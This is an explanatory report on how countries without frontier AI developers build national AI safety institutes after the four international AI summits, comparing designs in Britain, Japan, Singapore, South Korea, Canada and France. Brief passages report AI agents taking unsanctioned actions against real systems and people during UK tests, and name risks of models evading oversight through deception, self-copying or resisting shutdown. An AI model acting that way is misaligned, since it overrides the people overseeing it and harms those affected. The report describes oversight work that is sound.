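# How middle-power countries build national AI safety institutions after international summits

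## The AI summits and the countries that had to respond

Governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI) since November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. At the first two, many of them agreed that the most capable AI models need testing for dangerous abilities, and that governments should acquire the expertise to help test them. Companies in the United States and China train nearly all of these models, so most of the governments involved have to work out how to examine and oversee foreign companies' products. Many have since founded an AI safety institute, a public body that studies and tests advanced AI models.

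None of the texts from the four summits is binding law. They are closer to the guidance governments issue at home, which sets out intentions or good practice but creates no duties a court would enforce. The texts differ a good deal in who signed them and how much the signatories undertook to do.

### Frontier AI and why its risks cross borders

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build products on it. The company that trains the model is its developer (called a "provider" in EU law), and an organisation that uses the model, or a product based on it, is a deployer. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by governments at the first summit and published by the UK government, uses much the same definition but also includes some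 specialised systems with comparably harmful capabilities.

A definition of this kind changes whenever the technology improves, which makes it hard to write into a statute. Some legislators have used training compute as a proxy, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) gives two examples. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" starting at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

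A government in Nairobi or Ottawa has a stake in a model from California because training fixes much of what the model can do, and every product that uses the model inherits those abilities. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the developer's choice of training data and safety tuning, but the imagery can appear in any country where people use the model. The local police can pursue the person who generated it, but Schwab and colleagues note that the local government "cannot license or tax" the developer. A model-level duty, which is a legal duty on the developer concerning the model itself, would deal with the problem at its source, but a country without developers finds this sort of duty hardest to impose. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are even harder to control from outside because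 the developer also loses control of them after release.

The most severe risks under discussion are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that resist correction or shutdown. There is now some evidence for the last of these. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers each described AI agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events across ten test runs. Events during testing are weaker evidence of danger to third countries than harm in ordinary use would be, but they suggest why a government might want its own people to examine a model before its citizens depend on it.

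There is also a strategic worry that countries outside the AI race may struggle to get access to frontier AI, while their adversaries find it much easier to use it against them. Anton Leicht, an analyst who writes about these countries, summarised this worry in *What AI Summits Are For* (February 2026), drawing on an essay he had written with Sam Winter-Levy.

These governments care about more than AI's risks. Much of their domestic AI policy concerns computing power, skills, local languages and home-grown industry, and Schwab and colleagues concede that for many of them, getting a fair share of AI's benefits is more pressing than risk. Over four summits, the official texts also shifted toward these concerns.

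### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the British government's AI Safety Summit, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.

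The governments made modest commitments. They resolved to identify risks of shared concern and build "respective risk-based policies", including tools for safety testing, metrics for evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) and "relevant public sector capability". They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier safety. Each country could adapt these commitments to its own circumstances and laws. The governments affirmed that developers of frontier AI bear a particularly strong responsibility for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans. The declaration did not commit any government to founding an institute and placed no duty on developers.

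A smaller group went further on the second day. In the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and ten companies agreed on the importance of collaborating to test the next generation of models. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group did not include China or any country in Africa, Latin America or the Gulf. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI, the only one from continental Europe. Governments planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in public capacity for testing. The participants also acknowledged that models should be tested both before and after release. Much of the institutes' later work depends on testing before release, which is called pre-deployment testing.

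In that statement, governments recognised an increasing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". That gives almost no role to countries without developers, such as Singapore or Australia. These countries stood to benefit indirectly. Governments that tested models would plan to share results with countries where a model was due for deployment, if they could do so safely, and the United Kingdom offered to help partners develop their own capability. The participants added that none of this reduced governments' responsibility to protect their citizens from models deployed on their territory, but they did not say how a government could do that without access to the model.

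Commentators at the time described a broader and firmer commitment than the chair's statement records. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, wrote that twenty-eight governments and leading companies had jointly committed to safety-testing advanced models before release. The chair's statement lists only ten countries and the EU. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that seven leading laboratories committed to pre-deployment testing at the new British institute. In the chair's statement, the companies recognise the importance of collaboration but do not agree to hand over any particular model. This difference mattered later, when institutes had to negotiate access one company at a time.

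The countries at the summit also agreed to support an international scientific assessment, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). This has since become the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Before the summit, British officials had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. The United Kingdom and the United States both used the summit to announce national AI safety institutes. A policymaker familiar with the international talks told CSIS that binding rules were unlikely soon, and no summit since has produced any.

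### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the next meeting, the AI Seoul Summit, which dropped "safety" from its name. It produced three government texts, which the Australian government reprinted together (*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Leaders of the EU and the same ten countries that had joined the testing statement at Bletchley agreed to the Seoul Declaration and an annexed Statement of Intent on safety science. The next day, ministers from twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed to a longer Ministerial Statement. The countries included Mexico, a newcomer, but not China, Brazil or Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

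At the Seoul summit, leaders first included AI safety institutes in their texts as a shared project. They supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand such institutes, research programmes or other relevant bodies, and stated an ambition to develop an international network of them. That network now exists and has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. Governments could sign without planning to create an institute, and the wording also covered research programmes and supervisory bodies.

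Ministers were more specific about danger than the leaders. They recognised that risks could be severe if a model gave meaningful help to people seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. They did not agree on thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe without mitigation, but planned to work with companies and researchers to identify them, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France. The ministers again limited their own role in external evaluation to models developed in their jurisdictions. They also acknowledged that tests must take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, a point that came up again in New Delhi.

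The Seoul summit already covered more than safety. Leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals, and ministers gave each its own section in their statement, with passages on support for start-ups and the use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance.

Companies made the more exacting promises. Sixteen agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policy documents. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and describe how it would keep risk below them. If no mitigation could keep risk below the thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies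 would also share with trusted actors, including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish.

The text describes these commitments as voluntary, and the companies make most of the decisions under them. Each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed them. A company's "home government" is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so a company in San Francisco can fully keep its commitments while giving its sensitive findings to the US government and only the public framework to Brazil or Nigeria. The phrase "trusted actors" also allows the company to share its findings more widely if it chooses.

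The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen signatories, six of them from outside the United States and China: Mistral AI of France, Cohere of Canada, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. In the same press release, Bengio welcomed the commitments and added that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". More organisations had signed by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

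Companies did at least produce documents that outsiders can grade. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks of twelve developers and gives a written rationale for each of its 780 scores. A written framework does not prove that a company would hold back a profitable model, but it gives an institute or a regulator something to hold the company to. None of the government texts from Seoul is as precise.

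### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its main text was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, which reached EU member states as a Council of the European Union document (2025). The statement had 61 signatories, including China, India, France, Germany and the African Union, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). When EU member states voted to endorse it, the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) listed it as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument.

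The United States, which had the most frontier developers, and the United Kingdom, which had hosted the first summit, refused to sign the third summit's declaration. Their reasons had little in common. Vice-President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry, while a spokesman for the British prime minister complained that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). China, which had stayed out of the Seoul texts, signed the declaration.

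Vance told the delegates in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, as Nover (2025) reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*. European leaders partly agreed with his approach. President Emmanuel Macron favoured cutting red tape, though he argued that people would reject AI as unreliable without some regulation, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said the EU would reduce bureaucratic hurdles. Vance also told countries buying AI that partnering with cheap suppliers from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Only weeks before, the Chinese company DeepSeek had made a strong reasoning model freely available. For countries that build no frontier models, the debate in Paris was as much about whose models to buy as about how to test them.

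For the companies, the summit was the deadline for the frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

### New Delhi, February 2026, and the summits to come

India's AI Impact Summit was the first of the series in the Global South. The headline of Nolan (2026), *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, also mentioned a "$200 billion boost". The list of endorsers grew for some time after the declaration was adopted. The Week counted 88 countries and organisations at adoption. The copy on the Indian embassy in Belgrade's website, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 87 countries plus the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. The embassy's list includes the United States, the United Kingdom and China.

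They could agree because the declaration requires so little of them. In about two pages, it uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety", "frontier" or "risk". Most of the text concerns access to computing resources, the spread of successful applications, skills, AI for science and energy efficiency, and the typical verb is "take note". A short section on "secure and trusted AI" comes closest to the Bletchley agenda. In it, the signatories recognise a voluntary online collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices. The Week also noted that the earlier summits had put significant emphasis on frontier risks and safeguards, whereas India put economic growth and social inclusion first.

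Companies again made a separate pledge, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed it, along with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI (Telecom Live, *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*). They promised to share anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI, to inform government policy on jobs and skills, and to strengthen evaluations in more languages and cultural settings (IANS, *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*). *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) called the language commitment "clear, albeit nonbinding". Neither promise requires companies to withhold a dangerous model, as the Seoul undertaking did. Still, the language commitment may matter more to Kenya or India than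 its modest wording suggests, because a safeguard that works in English can fail in Swahili or Tamil, and a developer in California has little commercial reason to check.

The table shows who put their names to each government text.

| Text | Countries, besides the EU | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 (New Zealand joined later) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
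| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 61 signatories in all | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 87 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The summit texts that cover testing and institutes in most detail had the support of ten countries, mostly rich allies of the United States, while the most widely supported text mentions neither. Leicht, writing on his way to New Delhi, said the summit series began as a slightly premature safety forum, became a contest of "naive boosterism" in Paris, and then risked trying to cover everything. He expected no binding governance from the summits because America and China would make the decisions about the technology itself and resist outside attempts to steer them. He considered summits useful for sharing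 information and striking deals, but thought the serious work was national strategy.

The record up to New Delhi supports his view on binding rules. It is less clear that safety has left the agenda for good. Nichols (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that in November 2026 Canada and other governments, along with developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, backed a separate text, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

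Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, a Swiss minister announced in July 2026 (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)). The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The second priority covers the use of AI, where a country without developers has most influence. The United Arab Emirates is to host in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

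### Which countries count as middle powers

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Their criteria have included military and economic weight, regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies and how a country describes itself. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly, and the choice of definition determines which countries' institutions are studied.

Schwab and colleagues attribute one definition of middle powers to a 2025 piece by Leicht, which describes them as the "most advanced economies" outside the United States and China. They object that this leaves out countries whose rules matter for other reasons. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on developers in the study's sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Schwab and colleagues instead define a middle power as a country that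 hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate how models are created, but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how companies deploy them there. To decide whether a country hosts a frontier developer, they ask whether any developer headquartered there had trained a model at or above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026, according to published third-party estimates.

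In February 2026, Leicht described middle powers as countries that lack frontier AI development but have enough "economic, institutional or strategic capacity" to matter well beyond their borders. This wording is closer to the other account's than the 2025 phrase would suggest. The two accounts now differ mainly on how much capacity a country needs to qualify.

France and Canada are advanced economies, so they easily pass the first test. The second is harder because Mistral and Cohere both train and release general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues call the two countries boundary cases but include them because estimates put both companies below the cut-off of 10²⁶ operations. However, Mistral joined the Bletchley testing statement, and both companies signed the Seoul commitments, which apply only to frontier models. A company can therefore count as a frontier developer under those commitments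 but not in the researchers' classification. The cut-off also means that France would leave the group if Mistral trained a single model above it, even though France's position towards American and Chinese models would be unchanged.

The United Kingdom is arguably the hardest country to classify. It is an advanced economy, and Schwab and colleagues include it. But Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, is based in London, and in 2023 CSIS described the United States and the United Kingdom as together hosting the vast majority of leading labs. The country counts as a middle power only if DeepMind is treated as part of its American parent. (Google and Google DeepMind are listed as two companies in the Bletchley testing statement but as one in Seoul.) Treating DeepMind this way is reasonable given its ownership, but British law can reach its staff and offices in a way that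 Kenyan law cannot. Lessons from the British institute may not apply to countries without such a laboratory.

The definitions differ most clearly over Kenya. It is not among the most advanced economies on any ranking, and whether it has the capacity Leicht requires is a matter of judgement. Schwab and colleagues include it because of what it is drafting, though it scores lowest (3.42, against 8.15 for France) on the composite index they use to show the range of their sample. The United Arab Emirates has money, computing ambitions and a summit to host, so it fits Leicht's later wording well, but it fits the earlier wording less certainly. Two Emirati organisations signed the Seoul commitments, as many as from South Korea and more than from France or Canada. Schwab and colleagues nonetheless treat the country as one without a frontier developer and do not list it among their boundary cases.

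Defining middle powers by their position is more useful for a study of institutions, because it identifies the problem these governments share. A middle power is a country that influences how AI is used, bought or regulated but has no company training frontier models. The definition does not depend on money or staff, so it can include both wealthy and poor states, whose means of building an institute differ greatly.

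The European Union is not a country, but it endorsed the texts of all four summits in its own right, and Schwab and colleagues count it as the twentieth jurisdiction in their sample, alongside two of its members, France and Germany. It serves mainly as a comparison. Schwab and colleagues find that no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation requirement on model developers, so the AI Act shows what a group of states without a frontier developer can require when its market is large enough.

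Much of the law in EU member states also comes from the Union. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies in France and Germany without a separate national statute. A French institute therefore works alongside binding duties that France did not have to enact alone, while South Korea, Canada and the United Kingdom must write their own or do without. The compute thresholds also differ. A model trained with, say, 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk under the EU's rules, but its developer would be too small to disqualify its home country as a middle power.

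## What an AI safety institute is and how countries have built theirs

The governments at Bletchley Park agreed to build public expertise in testing advanced AI, but they left open what kind of organisation should hold it. Most of those that followed through have created a small public body, staffed by technical specialists, that tests advanced models but cannot order developers to do anything. They have differed much more over where to put it. Some governments run the institute from inside a ministry, some have given the job to a university centre or a research laboratory, and Canada has split it among three organisations. The choice affects whom an institute can hire, how independent it is, and whether its findings reach decision-makers.

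### The first wave

In October 2024, when AI safety institutes were about a year old, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something close to one: the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. The paper used "first wave" only for the British, American and Japanese institutes, which had the most in common.

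All three institutes worked on the frontier risks named at Bletchley and left the rest of AI policy to other parts of government. They were state bodies built around technical expertise. Araujo and colleagues give reasons for each choice. Agencies for particular sectors can deal with AI in their own fields, but frontier models change so quickly that governments benefit from one body devoted to them. Public status gives an institute some weight with companies and may let it see sensitive information held by other agencies. An institute that does technical work also attracts technical experts. The British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, known for research on using debate between AI systems to make them safer, and the American one recruited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback.

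State backing separates an institute from private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which also test frontier models before release. Araujo and colleagues left out the Chinese AI Safety Network, a group of Chinese organisations sometimes described as China's equivalent, because they found little government involvement in it and could not tell whether its members would have done the same projects anyway.

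A body can count as an AI safety institute without the word "safety" in its name. Araujo and colleagues included several with other names because their governments described them as safety institutes, other analysts grouped them together, and they played that role at international meetings. They compared this with environmental policy, where Brazil has a ministry of the environment, the United States has an agency and France has a ministry for the ecological transition. Several names have since changed, so this convention has proved sensible.

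### Research, standards and cooperation

Araujo and colleagues sort the institutes' work into three functions, with evaluations playing a part in each.

The research is mostly practical. By May 2024 the British institute had tested whether models could help with cyber-attacks, provide expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that might be misused, or carry out long sequences of actions in ways humans might struggle to control. It had also tested whether users could bypass the models' safeguards through prompts. It released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Beyond individual tests, the institute has been working out what a safety case for an advanced model would need to contain. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

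Work on standards means advising others on good practice. In July 2024 the US institute published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, which covered the main kinds of threat, how to set risk thresholds and how to protect models from theft. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's page *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* includes a more modest example, a July 2026 post on what evaluators should disclose about their tests. Such advice could matter a good deal to countries that rely on others' test results, because a score is hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluators obtained it.

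Cooperation covers the institute's dealings with companies, academics, other governments and the Network. An institute can also help build scientific agreement about what the risks are, which is difficult for a ministry without researchers.

Countries need not perform all three functions equally. Araujo and colleagues distinguish between "upstream" institutes, which develop new tests, and "downstream" institutes, which adopt tests that others have developed. In 2024 they placed Britain and the United States upstream, although only Britain had published much. Japan's institute had said it would not do research and development and planned to draw on its partners' work. Araujo and colleagues expected the EU and Canada to end up downstream too, given their money, talent and access to leading companies.

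For most middle powers, it is realistic to start downstream, by adopting tests that others have developed. This is cheaper, and ten governments would gain little from each developing their own test of whether a model helps users make bioweapons. But an institute that only adopts tests still needs staff who can judge their quality, and it depends on its partners to choose the right risks. A government worried about fraud in a local language, for example, may find that none of its partners has written a test for it.

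### How an institute differs from its neighbours

A regulator enforces rules and can usually punish those who break them. The first-wave governments gave their institutes no such powers, with the main exception of the EU's AI Office, which both regulates and evaluates. Araujo and colleagues see advantages in institutes without these powers. Decisions about budgets, welfare payments or appointments require elaborate procedures to keep them fair and transparent, so a body that doesn't make them can stay small and move quickly. It also avoids some of the political fights over how strictly to regulate AI.

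Schwab and colleagues classify nine bodies in their sample as "dedicated AI regulators", but these include the British, Canadian, German, Indian and Australian institutes, which have no enforcement powers. The label seems to mean that a government created the body specifically for AI. Of the 144 public bodies they found to have some role in governing general-purpose AI, only 31 were created for AI. Most of the others are ministries and sectoral regulators that took on AI later.

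The boundary between safety institutes and standards bodies is less clear. Standards bodies bring together companies, experts and governments to agree on technical specifications, which companies can then adopt. An institute can supply the tests and evidence behind a specification, but some critics cited by Araujo and colleagues think institutes may duplicate existing work. For example, the US government placed its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which already had a programme for assessing the risks of AI models.

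A grant programme pays outside researchers to investigate questions of public interest. Britain has one for AI safety, called Safeguarded AI, in a research agency separate from its institute. Institutes also give grants, sometimes to each other. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced that its institute would contribute C$1 million to the British institute for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. But an institute should also have employees who could start testing an unreleased model if a developer offered the government confidential access next week, whereas a pure grant programme would have to call for proposals.

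Some bodies that governments call institutes may not meet this demanding criterion. Schwab and colleagues record each body's formal powers, but not whether it has the staff, money or technical ability to use them, which is the most important thing to find out about many of the newer institutes.

### What has changed since 2024

The number of institutes has grown. Schwab and colleagues, who exclude the United States from their sample, count eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body as of July 2026. Six were already on the 2024 list, and the five additions are South Korea, India, Australia, Germany and Switzerland.

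The dataset includes a body when a law, strategy or other official document names it. It therefore includes a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill, but would omit a team that works inside a ministry without official mention. Inclusion is good evidence that a government has committed to an institute on paper, but weaker evidence that the institute has opened.

Araujo and colleagues also tentatively predicted that a second wave of institutes might combine safety with innovation and the benefits of AI, an approach that could appeal especially to developing countries. They pointed to France, which was about to turn the safety summit into an "action" summit, and to India, where people involved in the debate cared most about health, education and farming but accepted that safety mattered.

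The prediction looks partly right. Governments seem to have changed their justification for AI safety institutes more than the institutes' purpose. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, June 2026), ministers promised a "responsible, safe, and sovereign AI industry" and treated trust in AI largely as a condition for its wider use. But the Canadian institute has moved towards testing frontier models.

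### The word "safety" and the name of the Canadian institute

As the politics changed, some of these bodies dropped "safety" from their names. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The Network dropped the word in December of that year.

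A new name can signal that ministers want different priorities, but what an institute goes on to test and publish is better evidence. In July 2026, the British institute disclosed unsanctioned actions by AI agents, which are a central concern of AI safety under any name. Not every country has followed the trend, and Australia still called its new body an AI safety institute when it announced its plans.

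It is unclear at first sight whether Canada's institute has changed its name. Schwab and colleagues write that the government has renamed it the "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute", which they shorten to AAMES. Canadian officials do not use that name. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), a statement of 13 October 2026, refers to the "Canadian AI Safety Institute". The announcement of the national strategy by the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) also uses the old name, as does the OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), an entry that an analyst updated on 28 July, two days before Schwab and colleagues closed their dataset.

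The institute's own web page also uses the old name, but it is weaker evidence than the October statement because it still uses the Network's old name too and may be out of date. Officials wrote the October statement about two months after Schwab and colleagues published their paper, for an announcement with a foreign government that had renamed its own institute.

The supposed new name is almost identical to the one the Network adopted in 2025, so the researchers most likely confused the two. Officials may instead have planned a change and not carried it out. The current name is the Canadian AI Safety Institute, or CAISI, which has the same initials as the American centre.

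The distinction between safety and security is also partly an English one. French uses *sécurité* for both, including in the Canadian institute's French name (ICSIA). This probably explains why a quotation in the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) refers to the "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security". English usage is shifting too. The two governments called their 2024 agreement a partnership on the "Science of AI Safety", but in their October 2026 statement they called its renewal a partnership on "AI security", though evaluation methods and frontier risks remain at its centre.

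### The United Kingdom: a directorate inside a ministry

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. It is directly within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues put its funding at about £100 million until 2030 and its staff at dozens of researchers. The US institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff at the time.

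This arrangement let the government go from a press release to an institute in only seven months, without waiting for Parliament. Researchers who find something alarming can tell the responsible minister directly. They can also work with other parts of government on subjects such as biological weapons, where much of the knowledge is secret.

This closeness makes the institute less independent. Schwab and colleagues note that it has no statutory mandate, so a minister can change its priorities without changing the law. The 2025 renaming showed how easily a government can change such a body's public identity. A directorate may also find it awkward to publish results that embarrass its own ministry, especially if the ministry wants investment from the companies being tested. This concern arises from how the institute is set up, and its willingness to publish the nineteen events from its own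 test runs is some evidence against it.

Other countries should be careful about copying Britain's approach to hiring. Its success shows that a ministry can recruit leading researchers if the work is interesting and there is enough money. But Google DeepMind is nearby, which gives the British ministry a large pool of people who already know how to work on frontier models. A ministry in Canberra or Nairobi could adopt the same structure and still struggle to fill the posts.

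### Japan: an office that coordinates ministries

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, a government body that coordinates science policy. The institute is housed at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which belongs to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Its official role is to support the government by conducting surveys on AI safety, examining evaluation methods and creating standards. Araujo and colleagues could not determine the institute's budget.

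An office like this suits a government that expects existing ministries to do most of the work. The departments that buy AI systems, supervise banks or run hospitals need to agree on what makes a good test, and they are more likely to accept a definition they helped write. The office also needs fewer scarce specialists than one that invents its own tests.

The main drawback of an office without its own research and development is limited technical depth. It has to take much of its method from abroad and may find it harder to attract researchers who want to do original work. Coordination can also be slow. An office that needs several ministries to agree will probably produce careful guidance, but it is less suited to answering a developer before a release date.

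### Singapore and South Korea: institutes with a research host

In May 2024 Singapore designated an existing organisation, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. The government had awarded the centre about $37 million in set-up funding in 2022, before it took on this role. That figure often appears beside the budgets of other institutes, but it is a poor measure of what Singapore spends on testing advanced AI. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether the centre had become an institute like those of the first wave or had mainly acquired a title.

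South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large laboratory funded by the government.

An AI safety institute is easier to start inside a research organisation. The organisation already has computers, contracts and people with doctorates, and it can usually offer researchers more freedom to publish than a ministry can. A university centre is also somewhat independent of the government of the day, which may make its results more credible to outsiders.

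A university centre is also further from government decision-makers. A professor who discovers a dangerous capability may not know which official to call, and the official may not be obliged to listen. Singapore has partly dealt with this by putting much of its practical guidance elsewhere, so its university centre does not have to implement the whole policy alone. Schwab and colleagues describe several government documents and toolkits on testing, including AI Verify, which names specific technical attacks that testers should try. The government also committed in its 2023 national strategy to testing frontier models itself.

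The Korean arrangement raises a different problem because the host laboratory also develops AI and other digital technology. The institute's safety researchers therefore share a parent organisation with people whose job is to help Korean industry advance. This need not distort the results, and the developers can be useful colleagues, but the institute would be more credible if it could publish a finding critical of a Korean model without its host's approval.

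### Canada: grants combined with government projects

The Canadian government launched its institute on 12 November 2024, according to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry ministry, leads the institute and relies on two other organisations for much of the research. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, funds projects that academics propose, and the National Research Council, the government's research organisation, works on questions that officials choose.

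Hemmadi reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* that Canada's April 2024 federal budget provided C$50 million for the institute, of which C$27 million went to CIFAR for academic research. Britain had given its institute roughly three and a half times Canada's total at 2024 exchange rates. Hemmadi also reported that the Canadian government had not yet decided whether its institute would test models before their release.

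The institute's stated purpose is to advance the science of AI safety so that governments can "understand and act on the risks of advanced AI systems". Its work covers fraud and impersonation using synthetic content, as well as systems that might be dangerous or hinder human oversight. Its government-directed projects include joint tests with other countries and guidance for developers, users and the public.

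Giving so much to academics made sense for Canada, which has strong AI research centres in several cities. It let the government draw on hundreds of experts without persuading them to become civil servants, and academics can criticise a ministry more freely than its employees can. Grants can also cover subjects that a small testing team might neglect, such as fairness and bias, which some critics said the first wave of institutes paid too little attention to. In March 2026 CIFAR announced more than C$1 million for work on "sociotechnical" problems, which concern how AI systems and society affect each other.

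But professors choose questions that interest them and may take years to answer them. They are also poorly placed to test a confidential model in the few days before its release. The Canadian government appears to have reached a similar view, because it has since put more effort into its own testing. In *AI Safety Lab Lead (RCO)*, a job advertisement online in May 2026, the National Research Council of Canada sought someone to set up a laboratory and run "advanced evaluations at scale on frontier AI models". The new lead would build a team, create the computing infrastructure, and develop new benchmarks and standard protocols. This is upstream work, which Araujo and colleagues had thought Canada unlikely to take on. An expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues confirmed the division between academic and government-directed research. The expert saw the new laboratory as additional capacity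 but did not expect broad AI regulation to follow.

The prime minister's office said the June 2026 strategy would expand the institute's ability to carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". According to *Canada's AI for All Strategy*, a summary by the law firm Blakes, the government intends to invest C$50 million in the expansion to support technical research, evaluations and monitoring of new risks. This equals the original budget, so if all of it is new money, it doubles what the government has committed since 2024.

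Canada's arrangement raises questions about its institute's independence. The ministry that leads the institute also promotes the Canadian AI industry, and the institute's partners include the developer Cohere, according to a minister's briefing note from September 2025 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025)). Araujo and colleagues reported the same concern about the first wave of institutes, whose close relations with companies had been productive but might affect their impartiality. The concern is greater with Cohere than with an American developer because the ministry has an interest in Cohere's success.

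The split also makes management harder, because three organisations have to agree on priorities and a foreign partner or company may not know which of them to approach. The laboratory could make this easier if it becomes the obvious place to send a model.

### France and the newer institutes

In 2024 Araujo and colleagues listed France's institute as an AI Evaluation Center and could not determine its funding. In January 2025 the French government created a national institute for AI evaluation and security, known as INESIA, by grouping existing agencies. These agencies include the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the national laboratory for measurement and testing. INESIA has no separate legal identity.

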